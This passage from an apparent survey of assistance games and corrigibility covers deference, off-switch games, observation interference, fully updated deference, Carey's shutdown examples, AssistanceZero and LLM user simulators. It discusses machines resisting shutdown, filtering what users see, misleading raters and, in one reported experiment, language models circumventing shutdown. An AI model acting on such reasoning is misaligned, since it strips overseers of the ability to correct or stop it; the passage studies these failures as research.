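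Designers could instead give deference priority over the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks five separate objectives: deference, access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that such a machine accepts correction in the one-round game with private information. But this kind of guarantee can lower the average payoff. In the original file-deletion game, where the assistant can't send messages, always waiting reduces it from 1.75 to 1.

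### Controlling what the person sees

An assistant that leaves a decision to a person can still influence it by affecting what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever have a reason to show her less. They count an action as interference with her observations if another action would have had the same effects and rewards but given her more information.

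If the assistant has no private information, there is always a best joint policy without such actions. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. The person must decide whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she does best not to run it and gets 0, but with a log she can run it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

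When the assistant knows something the user doesn't, it has a reason to interfere with her choices. Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other programs. If it can't send her a message, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. This reason would disappear if it could tell her what it knows instantly and without confusion, but in practice she would need time to read the explanation and might misunderstand it.

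Whether the shorter list hides information depends on what the user knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint policy that avoids interference in this broader sense, which assumes the person understands the assistant's whole policy. They avoid the word "deception" partly because someone who knows the policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world, though few users know their assistant's policy that well.

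The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose it needs to know which of two types of computer she prefers, but both machines on offer are the same type. It could mislabel one and watch which she chooses. This helps if she picks whichever machine looks better to her, without trying to inform the assistant. If she can tell the assistant her preferences directly, it doesn't need to mislabel anything.

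The last reason is human error, which can arise even when neither side has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual would tell her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better, so she would value that setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she gets about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual leads to more mistakes when the difference is only 1, and these slightly outweigh the mistakes it prevents when the difference is 7.

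The result depends on people choosing exactly as the Boltzmann formula describes, and the difference is small. A real person might choose the better setting every time once the manual identified it. Emmons and colleagues did not test this with people.

In a simulated shopping game, a person chose one of five products, and an assistant could hide products from her before she chose. Each product's value had two parts, one that the person could see and one that the assistant might be able to see. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only made the outcome worse. The more it could see that she couldn't, the more products it was worth hiding, up to the point where she lost too much of her own information. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, leaving her only one to choose.

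## When the machine is confident and wrong

A machine that is certain what an action is worth gains nothing by leaving the decision to a person. This is harmless if the machine is right, but if it becomes certain of the wrong θ, it loses its reason to accept correction when people most need to correct it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this objection in an article on the website Arbital about the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine has fully updated once it has learned everything it can about what people want.

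### The argument, step by step

1. A machine that is uncertain about θ defers because it expects a person's decision to tell it something about θ.
2. It has other sources of evidence. A capable machine can watch people, read what they write and ask them questions until nothing more is worth finding out.
3. It then maximises the average of the rewards it still considers possible, as though it had a fixed objective.
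4. If its prior or its human model was wrong, the best outcome under that average may be far from anything people want.
5. People who notice this will try to correct the machine or switch it off, and it will have the same reasons to resist as any machine with a fixed objective.
6. A machine that expects to finish learning later has a reason to resist now, so that it is still running when it is ready to act.

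Suppose a machine considers three values of θ equally likely. Pursuing the right one is worth 100, pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, and a compromise is worth 40 whichever is right. If people switch the machine off, they will achieve 60 on their own. If these are the only options, the machine should let people switch it off, even though they are less capable than it is. But if it can stay on and study people until it knows θ before acting, and this reduces the payoff by 5, its expected payoff is 95, which is more than the 60 from being switched off.

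Yudkowsky considers making θ impossible to learn by observation. But the machine defers to people only because it thinks they tend to do what the true θ favours, so it can learn about θ by watching them. Their behaviour would reveal nothing about θ if it served equally well every value of θ the machine still considers possible, but then a capable machine could probably find something that served all of them better.

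The numbers above also depend on the machine believing that the person can be wrong. If it thought that she knew θ and never made mistakes, her decision to switch it off would prove that letting it continue, even just to study people, was worth less than shutdown. To resist, it has to conclude that she is mistaken. A machine whose hypotheses exclude the truth can easily reach that conclusion, because a mistake may be the only explanation it has for her decision.

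The kitchen robot considers only two hypotheses, that its owner loves coffee or that she loves tea. Each morning she has coffee multiplies the odds that she loves coffee by four. Suppose that after thirty such mornings the robot makes coffee at midnight, when she hates it, and she presses the off switch. The robot assumes that people press the switch 99% of the time when the drink is wrong and 1% of the time when it is right, so each press divides the odds by 99. If the robot is free to ignore her, she has to press the switch ten times before it stops making coffee. It then concludes that she has always loved tea, and makes her tea for breakfast.

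### Where Russell and Yudkowsky disagree

Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley), explains the objection with a machine that has three hypotheses: people want the universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. It might let them, since people would probably make more of what they want than it would by guessing. But it does better to ask which of the three they want, learn that it is red paperclips, and fill the universe with those.

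Alexander published replies from both sides. Russell objected that this machine is certain of something absurd, which could happen only if its designers had given every sensible hypothesis a probability of zero. A proper assistance-game machine starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. As long as it can still learn, it acts cautiously and asks permission. Russell added that "keep observing" is an action the machine can propose. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with it; otherwise, the machine has the usual reason to let people decide.

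Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also predict that moment and protect itself in advance.

They also disagreed about how much the approach achieves if it works only partly. Alexander had written that it moves the difficulty up a level, from writing down human preferences to writing down rules for inferring them. Russell argued that this is progress, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but objected that if people get the rule wrong, the machine will not let them fix it.

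They agree that a machine that has correctly learned θ needs no correction, and Yudkowsky accepts that a rule that reliably led a machine to the correct θ would produce one people could safely leave in charge. Alexander concludes that their main disagreement is "whether the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model" of what people want. Ruling that out requires the machine's hypotheses to include the true θ, or something close enough, and its model of the human to lead it to that hypothesis.

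Russell argued that a hypothesis close to the truth may be quite good. If the nearest available hypothesis gives people 99.9% of the value they would get from the true θ, they will probably still be far better off than without the machine. This is correct, but it measures closeness by results, not by how little the hypothesis leaves out. The hypothesis "loves coffee" omits only the time of day, yet it leads the kitchen robot to serve its owner the wrong drink at midnight. Yudkowsky believes that any rule anyone can currently state would end so far from human values that following it would destroy everything people care about. This is a much stronger claim than saying some rules would do so, and the exchange contains no proof of it.

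### Why obedience falls as the robot learns

A machine can become less obedient even when its model is perfect. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), using what they call a supervision POMDP. At each step, a person who knows θ gives the robot an order, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so some orders are mistakes.

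Suppose she likes one of two drinks one unit more than the other and β is 1. She then orders the drink she prefers 73% of the time, so an obedient robot is right equally often. A robot that remembers her orders can serve whichever drink she has ordered more often, and follow her latest order in a tie. By the third order it is right 82% of the time, and after hundreds it is almost always right. But it obeys the third order only 80% of the time, because it overrules her if the first two orders agreed and the third differs. In the long run it obeys only the 73% of orders that are correct.

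Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that takes the action with the highest expected reward, given all the orders so far, never does worse on average than an obedient robot, because obeying is always one of its options. It is completely obedient only if the person never errs. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, though the robot takes longer to learn from them.

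These results assume that the robot has the right list of features, such as the strength of a drink or its temperature. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose list left out features the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose list included unnecessary features obeyed more than one with the correct list, and still eventually gained as much as possible.

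Suppose a robot assumes that only the strength of coffee matters to its owner, and that she values a cup steadily more or steadily less as strength increases. She orders the medium-strength coffee because it is the only decaffeinated one. Under the robot's assumption, either the strongest or the weakest cup must be best, so it ignores her order. If the robot also considered caffeine, it could explain her choice. If caffeine turned out not to matter to her, it could learn that from later orders.

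The robot in these simulations ignored its prior and used the θ that made the orders so far most probable. This is less accurate than full Bayesian inference, but Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot obeys the first order whenever some θ within reasonable bounds makes that order best. Its actions also stay the same if β is wrong. The theoretically best robot has neither guarantee, so they recommend approximations that err toward obedience while the models may be wrong.

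### A sign error and an off switch

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that it is a bug, changing the supervision model so that the robot's reward function can contain a mistake.

In the main example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. One time in ten, the programmers have written a plus instead of the minus. The robot doesn't consider this mistake possible, and it assumes people give the right order at least 99% of the time.

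A faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says. It may learn from her orders that θ is 1, but this only makes it keener. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so even if everything else goes as well as it can, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Carey then adds an off switch that the person can use after the robot commits to the risky action but before the damage occurs. Shutdown is worth 0, and the faulty robot still expects 2 or 54, so it ignores the command and the average stays the same. If the programmers instead force the robot to obey shutdown commands, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. The average rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

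This works only if the robot can't avoid the switch. When Carey gives it another route to the risky outcome, a faulty robot takes that route. Two changes to the rewards fail to solve the problem:

- The programmers could attach a large reward to shutdown. Then a correct robot shuts itself down as well, and the average is 0.
- They could make shutdown worth whatever the robot would have expected from continuing, an idea called utility indifference. This works if the other route costs the robot something. If the route brings it even a slight gain, perhaps because it can use the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch.

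Carey says that, with only trivial changes, the examples would show a wrong prior causing the same failures. The examples prove that these failures are possible, but they can't show how likely the failures are, because the 10% and the −50 are invented. Still, an off switch exists for cases where something else has gone wrong, and a switch that works only when the reward function is correct is not much use then.

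As a remedy, Carey proposes a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the robot's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could fit within the CIRL framework but does not construct one.

### How many parts have to be right

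Alexander Turner, one of the inventors of attainable utility preservation, made a broader criticism in response to *Human Compatible*, that the design depends on getting several components right enough. The machine needs a suitable prior, a model of how people make mistakes and an account of what they believe. It also has to identify the person it is supposed to serve. This is hard if the machine builds its own picture of the world as it learns, because designers have to specify in advance which part of that picture is the person. If they get this slightly wrong, the machine will work out the preferences of something that isn't a person.

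If a design had five such components, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all five would be right only 59% of the time. Turner grants that it would be silly to dismiss a research programme by listing problems it has yet to solve, but argues that other designs may tolerate errors better. For example, a machine could predict how highly a person would rate each action after long thought, and take the action with the highest predicted rating. Turner expects errors in these predictions to be much less dangerous. But a machine that compares many actions will tend to pick ones whose ratings it has overestimated, so this design isn't obviously safe either.

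Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a theorem that shows how demanding the requirements can be. A CIRL machine never stays on when an attentive person would want it off, provided that:

- it has learned the hidden variable from its observations
- it controls whether it shuts down
- the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily
- it knows everything the person has observed, apart from the hidden variable

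These conditions are sufficient, so a machine that fails one of them might still shut down when it should. But people do press buttons by mistake, and they often know things their machines don't.

### Leaving nothing out

The most direct repair is a prior that gives every possibility some probability. This would work in Carey's example. Suppose the faulty robot knows that θ is 1, assigns a 1% probability to a sign error in its reward function, and expects people to order an unnecessary shutdown 0.5% of the time. A shutdown command would raise the probability of a sign error to about 67%. The expected value of continuing would then be 0.33 × 54 − 0.67 × 50, or about −16, so the robot would shut down.

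It is hard to make a machine's uncertainty cover errors that nobody has thought of. Carey argues that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would need approximations, which could contain mistakes too. Hadfield-Menell conceded a similar point when speaking to AXRP. He sees assistance games primarily as an analytical tool, and said that building a current system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because today's inference methods can't track enough uncertainty.

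Even a hypothesis on the list can become so improbable that correction takes too long, as when the kitchen robot's owner had to press the switch ten times. If the robot's designers stopped any hypothesis from falling below 1%, two presses would be enough. But the robot could then never be more than 99% sure of anything, so it would keep asking about any decision where a mistake would be serious. It would still conclude that she loved tea, because no hypothesis on its list involves the time of day. And putting every possible reward function on the list brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that behaviour alone can't rule any of them out.

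Yudkowsky suggests that the machine may need to treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its reasoning about θ will reach the wrong answer however carefully it reasons, even after allowing for that evidence. He compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, who predicts perfectly, tells a man that he will die whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. Yudkowsky offers this as a direction for research and doesn't claim to know how to build such a machine.

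### Noticing that the model is wrong

A machine could instead check whether its hypotheses explain what people do, as the robot arm that inferred β along with θ did. Milli and colleagues propose a test for the supervision model. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders at the start and checks, for each one, whether the θ it would infer from that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If its list of features is adequate, the actions should almost always match, because their robot nearly always agrees with the first order it receives. If they differ too often, the robot obeys every order from then on.

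The owner's order for medium coffee would fail this test. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, the robot with the test did better than the one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing.

Carey describes an error that the test would miss because it doesn't make the robot's predictions worse. A person repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but the robot's model of the world treats them as the same action. The robot predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but then always performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

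### Shutdown as a separate commitment

Several recent proposals follow Carey in making shutdown independent of what the machine has learned. In one of them, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the machine learns the value of tasks from people's choices, but its designers build in the value of following a shutdown instruction.

The paper explains why the machine shouldn't learn both. If the data don't record whether people had asked for a shutdown, the machine learns a general preference for staying on or for shutting down, depending on which choice was more common. It then has a reason to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

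A built-in bonus for compliance is not enough. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 30, the machine will accept shutdown when three tasks remain but resist when four remain. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but every option that earned it would have the same infinite value, and the machine couldn't choose between tasks. In the paper's solution, the machine first compares its options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the tasks only to break ties.

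The proof assumes that people may err about tasks but not about shutdown, and the paper leaves open how to build such a ranking into a real system. Telling a machine about the ranking may not work. The paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models learned that they would be shut down when they began their next task. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown to finish. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, which developers intend to take precedence over the user's instructions.

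Nayebi considers a machine that learns its ranked objectives imperfectly. In the one-round game, the probability that it acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible is at most Cε. Here ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned objectives, and C is smaller when the safety margins between the objectives are wider. If the three margins are each 1, C is 3, so an ε of 0.01 gives a probability of at most 3%.

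Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires every margin to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ. One margin is always less than w, the weight on low impact, while that quantity is more than 8wγ/(1 − γ). The margin can exceed the quantity only if γ is below 1/9, so the machine must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now.

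*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies the machine's goal instead of ranking it below another one. It proves that designers can rewrite any goal that doesn't reward its own preservation into one that makes the machine accept updates. The machine receives its reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect, so it has nothing to gain by blocking an update. The theorem doesn't require the original goal to be correct, so it can apply to a machine that has learned the wrong θ.

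*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes making shutdown the machine's main goal and the task a secondary one. A machine able to get past its safeguards would then switch itself off. Carey counted this as a failure because a correctly programmed robot would shut down too, but the paper treats it as harmless, like a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. One danger is that the machine may misbehave to make people switch it off.

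The need for any of this depends partly on how often machines reach settled goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that they normally do, in which case deference based on uncertainty would have little effect. It also acknowledges Paul Christiano's rival view that training could make a machine's willingness to accept correction stable by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the leading accounts of the problem need substantial extra assumptions to support fears of catastrophe, and finds that some proposed solutions make machines considerably less useful.

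A machine with a separate commitment to shutdown also gives up part of the advantage that Milli and colleagues proved, because it has to obey a shutdown command even when it correctly judges the command to be a mistake. A self-driving car built this way would stop if a toddler in the back seat told it to. Designers would have to decide who can give the command and make sure stopping is safe, just as airlines keep a qualified pilot in the cockpit in case the autopilot switches off.

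## Computing an assistant, from small games to language models

The robots in the earlier examples can find their best moves with a little arithmetic because their games are tiny. In a larger game, an assistant has to work out how each action the person might take would change its beliefs, and what it should do next. The number of cases soon becomes unmanageable, so for years researchers solved assistance games only in simplified kitchens and small grids.

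### Planning over beliefs

In the sandwich-or-soup game, the person and the robot each have four possible actions. A plan for the robot is a first action and a further plan for each action the person might take in the meantime. There are 4 one-step plans, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-step plans, and more than four trillion three-step plans. Algorithms for POMDPs discard plans that are never best, but the number left can still grow very fast.

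To compare plans, these algorithms work out what each one is worth under each recipe and average the results over the robot's belief.

So far the person's way of acting is fixed. In the full game she plans too, so the imagined coordinator also has to choose a rule for her. With 64 choices per step, it has over a billion possible two-step plans.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, so when it considers a robot plan, it already knows how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. She knows which recipe she wants. The algorithm can therefore calculate what each of her actions is worth to her and keep only the best:

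V(σ, s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V(v(a_H), s′, θ)

Here σ is the robot's plan, a_R is its first action, and v(a_H) is the rest of the plan if the person does a_H. The maximum is over her actions and the sum is over the possible next states. With ten recipes, the algorithm calculates 40 values, one for each of her four actions under each recipe, instead of trying more than a million rules. Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut finds the best pair of policies. It also works for a person who makes mistakes, if the maximum is replaced with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one.

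In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

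Malik and colleagues could now solve larger kitchen problems, so they compared the solutions with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A robot using IRL failed to make the right meal up to half the time, while a person and robot following the solution to the assistance game always made it. In one example, the robot starts by preparing meat, which both dishes need. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing, because preparing bread could have signaled either dish.

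This teaching also made the pair less sensitive to human error. In a test with four recipes, they made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the simulated person took the robot's interpretation into account, even if she was only Boltzmann-rational. When she ignored the robot's interpretation, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was perfectly rational and 40% if she was not. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study with real people and describe the results as encouraging but very preliminary.

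The algorithm still stores a separate value for every θ, which is practical for six recipes but not for all the houses someone might want to build.

### An assistant that helps to build houses

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley set up an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person has a plan of a house that the assistant can't see. This plan is θ, and it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

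The two players share a score that rises by 1 when either places or breaks a block correctly and falls by 1 when either does so wrongly. Laidlaw and colleagues took the houses from a collection that other people had built in Minecraft, and trained the assistant on some houses and tested it on the rest.

They fixed a model of how people build and then looked for the assistant's best response to it, rather than searching for the best pair of policies. So unlike the cook who waited, the person in this game plans her moves around the assistant's beliefs only if the people whose behaviour the model copies did so.

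Reinforcement learning is the obvious way to find the best response. Laidlaw and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that tries actions and makes the ones that lead to higher scores more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but learned to build almost nothing when it couldn't.

The scoring explains why. If a block is right with probability p, placing it changes the score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so building raises the expected score only when the assistant is more than 50% sure. At the start of training it cannot yet predict what the person wants, so nearly every block it places loses a point, whereas standing still loses nothing. It would have to become good at guessing the plan before building was worthwhile, but the only feedback on its guesses is the score, which is noisy because it includes the person's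 moves and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong.

Two changes to the training helped slightly. One gave the assistant an extra incentive to place the correct blocks, and the other scored it only on its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the second change could be dangerous because the assistant and the person no longer share a score. The assistant may then gain by stopping the person from placing a block so that it can place the block itself.

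### Predicting the person and searching ahead

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules, including how to determine who has won. In an assistance game, what happens next depends on the person and the score depends on the hidden θ, so AssistanceZero has to predict both.

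A neural network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs: how promising each action is for the assistant, how much reward is still to come, how likely the person is to take each action, and how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house. The assistant uses them to search ahead as follows:

1. It picks an action that has done well in earlier simulations, or one that the network recommends and the search has seldom tried.
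2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and adds both actions to the imagined history, h′.
4. It predicts θ again from h′ and scores the two actions by their average reward, Σ P(θ | h′) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
5. It continues until it reaches a history it has not simulated before. There it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come, and updates the values of all the actions that led to that point.

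After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

Because the assistant predicts θ again in each imagined future, the search can account for what the assistant will learn from the person's next move. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a wall continues to the left, and a block there scores 1 if it belongs and −1 if it doesn't. Placing the block now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person's next move will show whether the wall continues, waiting is worth 0.6 before discounting, because the assistant will then place the block only if it belongs there. Meanwhile, it can dig the foundation, which requires little knowledge of the house.

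During training, the assistant plays many games with the simulated person. The network then learns to recommend the actions that the search chose and to make predictions that match what happened. Since the training program has the plan of every practice house, it can correct the network's estimate of θ directly instead of waiting for the score to reveal the error. Laidlaw and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting its estimates too closely to the latest houses. Without this precaution, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%. When they removed the network's memory of earlier moves, the assistant contributed nothing, as one would expect, since those moves contain the evidence about θ.

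They tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses from the test collection and a simulated person who imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the pair completed more of the house and the person did about a fifth less work. The results were the same when the trained assistant followed the network's recommendations without searching. The search therefore matters for training, and the advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during the game.

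### Which model of the person?

An assistant that responds perfectly to a bad model of human behavior may be useless to real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. For data, they recorded five people in 18 building sessions, and an experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the sessions.

Two of the models were trained with reinforcement learning, and one was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast, finishing 96% or more of a house in five minutes when real people finished 42%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly. The best imitator finished 17% in five minutes, probably because its small errors accumulated.

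The most useful models combined the two approaches by using the imitator's predictions to guide a search for actions that earn reward. The one that Laidlaw and colleagues chose finished 44% in five minutes. When they paired each assistant with every human model, the assistants trained with the two reinforcement learning models did worst. This is direct evidence, though from a single task, that assuming Boltzmann-rationality can produce a worse assistant.

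With the chosen human model, they compared AssistanceZero to two assistants that use methods similar to those of existing products. One predicted what the person would do next and did it for her when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The other also learned from recordings of the experienced human assistant, as chatbots learn from examples of good replies. Working alone, the simulated person needed 245 building actions. These assistants reduced this to 240 and 241, and AssistanceZero to 179.

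In the last test, 16 real people each built one house from the test collection five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the assistant trained on recordings, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. The order of the conditions varied so that practice would not favour any of them, and the participants did not know which assistant they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on recordings and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

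Sixteen people are enough to show that the assistant helps, but not to measure precisely how much. The participants had a complete plan in front of them, so the experiment tested whether a machine can infer a goal that a person already knows exactly. The assistant had learned from houses in the same collection, so its prior was close to correct. Nobody tried to switch the assistant off, so the experiment did not test how it would respond.

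### What fast algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee about how close it gets to the best joint strategy. The learning method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantees a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have received.

The difficulty is again the number of strategies. If the person has four possible actions and ten possible preferences, she has 4¹⁰ policies. An assistant with four responses has 4⁴ policies, which makes about 268 million pairs. To avoid checking them all, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the problem's diminishing returns. A pair of policies works like a menu in which each human action stands for one response by the assistant, and the person picks the response that best suits her preference. Adding an item to a short menu helps at least as much as adding it to a longer menu that includes everything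 on the short one. Fast methods exist for problems of this kind, and the most they can usually guarantee is a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best possible value.

Assistance games are no easier than other problems of this kind, since no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible score in every game unless RP = NP. That equality, which is thought unlikely, would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The limit comes from the hardest games, and an algorithm may do much better on an ordinary kitchen task. However, "efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the number of possible preferences, so with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences even an efficient algorithm would be far too slow to use.

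The guarantee also requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. Preferences may differ between rounds, so someone can want tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. But this requirement excludes a person who grows tired of coffee because the assistant keeps serving it, or who acquires a taste for whatever it serves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on what can be learned when preferences respond to earlier rounds.

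### Human ratings and hidden goals

Chatbots usually learn from people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot then trains to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This is reward learning followed by action, with the objective fixed by the time the chatbot trains on it.

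Laidlaw and colleagues see two problems with this. First, RLHF usually scores one reply at a time, which gives a chatbot little reason to ask questions. Suppose a user with two bookings writes "cancel my booking". If raters give 10 for cancelling the right one and 0 for the wrong one, a guess scores 5 on average. A question might score 4, since it leaves the job undone. Training on these scores teaches the chatbot to guess. If raters instead scored the conversation at its end and took off 1 point for the question, asking would score 9.

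The second problem is that raters reward what looks good, so a chatbot can earn a high score by misleading them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, regardless of what the person thinks of the result. But no program can read θ from a real person's mind, so to train an assistant this way, engineers need simulated people whose θ they already know.

*AssistanceZero* ends with a proposal for doing this with language models:

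- The actions are messages, and the state is the conversation so far.
- θ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection of things people might want.
- Another language model plays the user. It knows the task and may have had extra training on real conversations.
- When the conversation ends, a third model reads the task description and judges whether the assistant completed it.

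For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that the user would not notice. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would also gain nothing unless it fooled the judge. This protects less well than a reward that really depends on θ, because judges make mistakes too, and training can find and exploit them.

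In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this method. They took users' aims from real conversations with chatbots and gave them to the simulated user and the judges, but not to the assistant. They trained several copies of a small language model this way, varying only the simulated user.

One assistant was trained with an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, and another with a model that had first learned from real users' messages. Then 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one only 51% of the time, so the training had made no measurable difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58% of the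 time.

The judges' scores would not have revealed the problem. The first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing user it had trained with, but 72.9 with the realistic user. The assistant trained with the realistic user scored 88.7 with the role-playing user and 82.5 with the realistic one. Larger role-playing models did not produce significantly better assistants, whereas larger models trained on real messages did. As in Minecraft, the quality of the assistant was limited by the quality of the model of the person, and more capable models did not necessarily behave more like people.

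These results show that the recipe can improve a chatbot. People and judges rated the overall quality of its replies, so their ratings don't establish whether the assistant became better at recognising its own uncertainty.

*UserRL* (2025) also trains assistants in conversations with simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has simulated users evaluate the assistant after each turn from their own point of view, which may make them more realistic. But if developers used these evaluations as the reward, the assistant would again be trained to win approval rather than to achieve the hidden goal.

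A smaller change would be to keep RLHF but make the reward model uncertain. If training averaged the possible scores for each reply, however, the average-reward result would apply, and the chatbot would behave as though the reward model were certain. Training would therefore need to cover whole conversations, with users who want different things, to give the chatbot a reason to ask what a user wants.

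### Do language models ask?

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, they almost always did. Even the models that requested clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and they requested it less when given relevant passages.

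That study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in newer systems that search for sources and write long reports, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. They took detailed research questions and removed the kinds of information that real researchers had left out of their first attempts, such as the period, the technical terms or the criteria for a good answer.

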